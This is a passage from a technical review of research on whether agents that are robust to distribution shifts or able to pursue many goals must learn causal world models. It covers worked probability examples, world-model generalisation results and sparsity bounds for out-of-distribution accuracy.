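Under these assumptions, the optimal decisions for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the mechanisms of every variable that affects the utility. This holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable changing the spread of the utility but never its average.

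### How switching points reveal probabilities

The proof recovers probabilities by finding where the agent's decision changes. In an invented example, exposure to a virus can cause infection, and an agent decides whether to treat patients it knows nothing about. Treating an infected patient gains 3 units of utility, and treating a healthy one loses 1. We know these values, but not the probability p that an exposed patient becomes infected.

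If an intervention exposes everyone, treatment gains 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average. We now apply this intervention with probability q, and otherwise apply one that makes the patient healthy. The average gain from treatment becomes

q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.

When q is 0, the agent should not treat. As q rises, treatment becomes worthwhile at q = 1/(4p), provided p is above ¼. If the agent switches at q = 0.417, we can infer from its choices alone that the infection rate p is 0.6.

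We can repeat this with an intervention that exposes nobody. If only 10% of unexposed patients are infected, not treating is best, so we mix in an intervention that infects everyone and find that the decision switches at q = 0.833. Infection rates of 60% with exposure and 10% without it show that exposure affects infection. Finally, if we leave exposure alone and the switching point implies that 35% of patients are infected, half of all patients must have been exposed. For larger graphs, Richens and Everitt work backwards in the same way from the variables that directly affect the utility.

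An agent with some regret may switch in slightly the wrong place. If it can lose up to 0.1 units in the example, our estimate of p could lie anywhere between 0.55 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

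### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires a very rich set of shifts. It isolates one mechanism by fixing most other variables at chosen values, so it relies on dense shifts. If the SMS hypothesis is right, an agent will seldom meet such shifts and could do well without being robust to them. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not work out how much.

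*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, raises a different objection by pointing out that the theorem's agent receives the intervention as an input, whereas a real agent has to use its senses to work out what has changed. Richens and Everitt answer that handling known shifts is easier, so any knowledge it requires is also necessary for unknown ones. That is correct, but having to infer the shift makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. In the earlier pneumonia example, a rise in coughing could come from pneumonia or from pollen. An agent that sees only the rate of coughing can't respond well to both, so the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned.

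The theorem also doesn't show that the agent represents the causal model in a usable form. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer could reconstruct the model from the policy. A table listing the best action for every shift would qualify, even though it doesn't resemble a causal graph. The observer would need to know the utility function and the variables, and to see the agent's choices under a great many shifts.

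Training won't necessarily produce such an agent. Suppose a learner has unlimited labelled data from one environment, where Y causes X, and must then handle any change in the inputs or labels. The training data are usually compatible with either causal direction, so no algorithm can guarantee success without further assumptions or data. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to handle such shifts involves a hidden causal discovery problem.

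Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove one of the original restrictions by extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal instead of the environment. The agent moves among a finite number of states, sees the current state in full, and can reach any state from any other. The probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences.

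If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, an observer can recover every such P from its choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. The proof again uses choices between two options. For example, an agent might have to choose between making a transition happen at most 30 times in 100 attempts and making it happen more often. Its choice shows which outcome is more likely, and repeating the choice with numbers other than 30 narrows down P.

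This result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next state can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, with low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

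An agent can be competent at many goals in one environment without a full causal model. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can plan perfectly by knowing their joint distribution after each action, without knowing which affects the other. It would need to know the direction of the effect if a shift then altered one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result about goals to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state.

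### Planning when the shift is unknown

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the agent a causal model from the start. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning when an agent can't see the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it after every observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat each possible shift as an intervention on the causal model, so the agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and shift.

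Their example is a delivery rover that learned to drive in a mild climate and then moves somewhere with different friction and visibility. Suppose its wheels slip on 10% of moves on dry ground and 60% on ice, and it initially assigns equal probability to each surface. The probability of ice rises to 86% after one slip and 97% after two. The rover can compare the value of a cautious move that tests the ground with the value of driving straight on.

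Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that when unknown shifts are added, the best achievable value over any fixed number of steps is still the highest of a set of linear functions of the agent's probabilities. Many planning algorithms rely on this property. They report no experiments, and the number of possible shifts could make planning slow in practice. If each of ten mechanisms had one alternative version, there would be 1,024 combinations to consider, but only 11 if at most one mechanism could change. Sparse shifts would therefore let this kind of planning use much less computation, although the proof doesn't require them.

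### A fixed mechanism can still be learned wrongly

So far, the difficulty has been finding out which mechanisms exist and which have changed. A model can also fail when no mechanism has changed, because its learned copy of a mechanism is accurate only on inputs that were common in training.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, study this in world models, which predict how an action will change an environment. In a task called Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The training data come from experts, who nearly always move towards the block when they are far from it. A model can therefore predict the next state from the current one while ignoring the action. If T is the true mechanism and π(z) is the action that an expert takes in state z, the predictor

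T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

makes no errors on the experts' data. It agrees with the true mechanism on every training transition, but is wrong when an agent far from the block moves away from it.

Nam and colleagues tested models on new tasks that combined familiar positions and actions in ways that were rare in training. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a planner using each model succeeded. The first model received the true positions of the objects, while the other two received images.

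| Task | True positions | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 92.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| move around without touching the block | 100 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| push the block into a new orientation | 70.7 | 46.0 | 40.7 |
| insert a peg (training task) | 74.0 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| move around without touching the peg | 92.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| extract the peg | 16.7 | 6.0 | 11.3 |

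With the true positions, the model handled free movement well but did worse when it had to manipulate an object in a new way. Some of these new tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison can't rule this out because it includes no model trained on them. But the prediction errors point to a failure to generalise. The model's error on the next prediction was 1.2 times its original level when the agent avoided the block, and 476 times when the agent pushed the block into the new orientation. The second ratio is so large partly because the original error was tiny.

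The two image-based models failed to avoid the block even though the movement was easy to predict. New combinations of familiar positions can produce unfamiliar images, so a model may misread the scene before it makes any prediction. Another image-based model succeeded in 85% of attempts on the same task, so this failure is not inevitable.

### When each mechanism has few inputs

Nam and colleagues also give a condition under which new combinations are harmless. Suppose the next value of each variable k depends only on a small set of inputs u_k. If the model has identified these mechanisms correctly, and every value of u_k in the new task also occurred in training, then its total error is at most

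√(ε_1² + … + ε_K²),

where ε_k is its largest error on mechanism k over the training inputs. The state as a whole may be new, but no single mechanism receives an unfamiliar input.

Ten on-off variables have 1,024 possible combinations. If each variable's next value depends on only three of them, each mechanism has eight possible inputs, and far less data could cover them all. In Push-T, the block's position is irrelevant while the agent moves freely. If the block starts in many different places, the data may contain every pairing of the agent's position with a direction of movement. A model that ignores the block can then predict any free movement.

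The condition is less helpful when objects touch. The result of a push depends on the positions, angles and movements of both objects, so each mechanism has more inputs. A new way of gripping an object may then produce inputs that the training data did not cover. Nam and colleagues allow for separate mechanisms during free movement and contact, but the model must then recognise which applies. They present the result as a sufficient condition and do not claim that expert data are enough to identify the mechanisms.

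### How much can a shift amplify rare errors?

Some inputs are rare in training instead of absent. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure how much more common a shift can make them. For any event E, such as the model making a mistake, they compare its probability in training with its probability in the new environment. Their weight ratio is the lowest value this comparison can take for events that are not negligible in the new environment:

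ρ(ε) = the lowest P_train(E) / P_new(E), over all events with P_new(E) ≥ ε.

If the correct labelling rule is the same in both environments and a model's training error is below ε × ρ(ε), its error in the new environment must be below ε. The number of examples needed to guarantee this grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ(ε).

Suppose 1% of a model's training images show night scenes, but half of the new images do. If night scenes are otherwise the same in both sets, the ratio of a night scene's probability in training to its probability in the new environment is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. All the model's errors might occur at night, so guaranteeing an error below 5% in the new environment requires an error below 0.1% in the training environment, and about 50 times as many examples as without the shift. If training contained no night scenes, the ratio would be zero and there would be no guarantee.

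### Sparse dependence is not a sparse shift

Aaronson and colleagues get a stronger result for functions that depend on few features. If the true labelling rule and the learned one each use at most k of n features, only the features that either rule uses need a similar distribution in both environments. The others may change in any way. Searching for the right features adds a term proportional to k log n to the number of examples needed, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles that term.

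How well a model handles a shift depends on which features its learned rule uses, as well as which features the true rule uses. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training image. One rule ignores that pixel. Another gives the same answers as the first when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. Both fit the training data perfectly, but the second is always wrong when the pixel is yellow. A preference for rules that use few features favours the first.

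This kind of sparsity differs from the SMS hypothesis, which concerns how many mechanisms a shift changes. If a classifier uses three features out of a thousand, a dense shift could change the mechanisms of the other 997 without affecting its accuracy. A shift that changes only the target's mechanism is as sparse as possible, but it can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy however few features the classifier uses. A rule that uses few features also need not be causal. In the dust example, a model that used only the breathing test failed when the test's scale reversed.

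Aaronson and colleagues illustrated their theory with census data. They trained a model on data from California and used it to predict whether people in Texas earned more than $50,000. They varied how many of 711 columns the model used by penalising large coefficients.

| Columns used | Accuracy in California (held-out data) | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
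| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Using nearly all the columns seriously reduced accuracy in Texas, which the Californian data did not reveal. But the model with the best held-out accuracy in California, which used 449 columns, was only 0.6 points less accurate in Texas than the best model there. The columns also included many features chosen for other prediction tasks. The experiment shows an association between sparsity and robustness, but it doesn't test the theorem, because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

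### Does broad pretraining supply many environments?

Large pretrained models learn from data that many people produced in many places for many purposes. On one view, this variety works like a collection of unlabelled environments. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many domains favours learning causal structure, because a model can't do well in all of them otherwise. Richens and colleagues make a similar argument about varied tasks, which they suggest could explain how pretrained models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. In their simulation, the probabilities recovered from the agents' choices became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, which fits part of this argument. But those agents learned from random actions in small artificial environments, so the result is only weak evidence about large pretrained models.

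Other evidence suggests that suitable data can partly replace explicit causal structure. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph, trained on matched data. The graph gave no direct advantage in new conditions when the models could observe the whole environment, but it helped limit how far errors spread when they could observe only part of it. The paper also finds that learning robust causal representations from correlated sensor readings is practically intractable when the data contain few interventions. Varied data are therefore most useful when they include changes that separate causes from their correlates.

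The opposing view is that broad data only widen coverage, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. In the earlier example, raising the share of night scenes from 1% to 10% would raise the weight ratio from 0.02 to 0.2, whether or not the model had learned anything about light. Wider coverage may also explain CLIP's strong benchmark results, described in the previous section.

Nam and colleagues warn against assuming that more data alone will close the gaps in coverage. Their results include DINO-WM, which processes images with a network pretrained on a large general collection. Its success rate fell from 74% to 11% when the task changed from pushing the block to avoiding it. In a different environment, the rate rose from 60% to 89% when the task changed from moving a cube to moving the robot's arm without the cube. General training on images did not reliably prevent failures, but this is only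 a partial test of broad pretraining, because the part of DINO-WM that predicts the effects of actions was trained on the narrow expert data.

None of these experiments tested a large language model. Both views predict good performance on anything similar to the training data, but they make different predictions about combinations that never occurred there. In the example with ten on–off variables, a model that had learned the mechanisms could handle all 1,024 states after seeing the eight inputs to each mechanism, while a model that relied on coverage would fail on many states it had not seen. Testing this in a pretrained model requires a searchable record of its training data, to confirm that the data include the inputs to each mechanism but not the combinations being tested.
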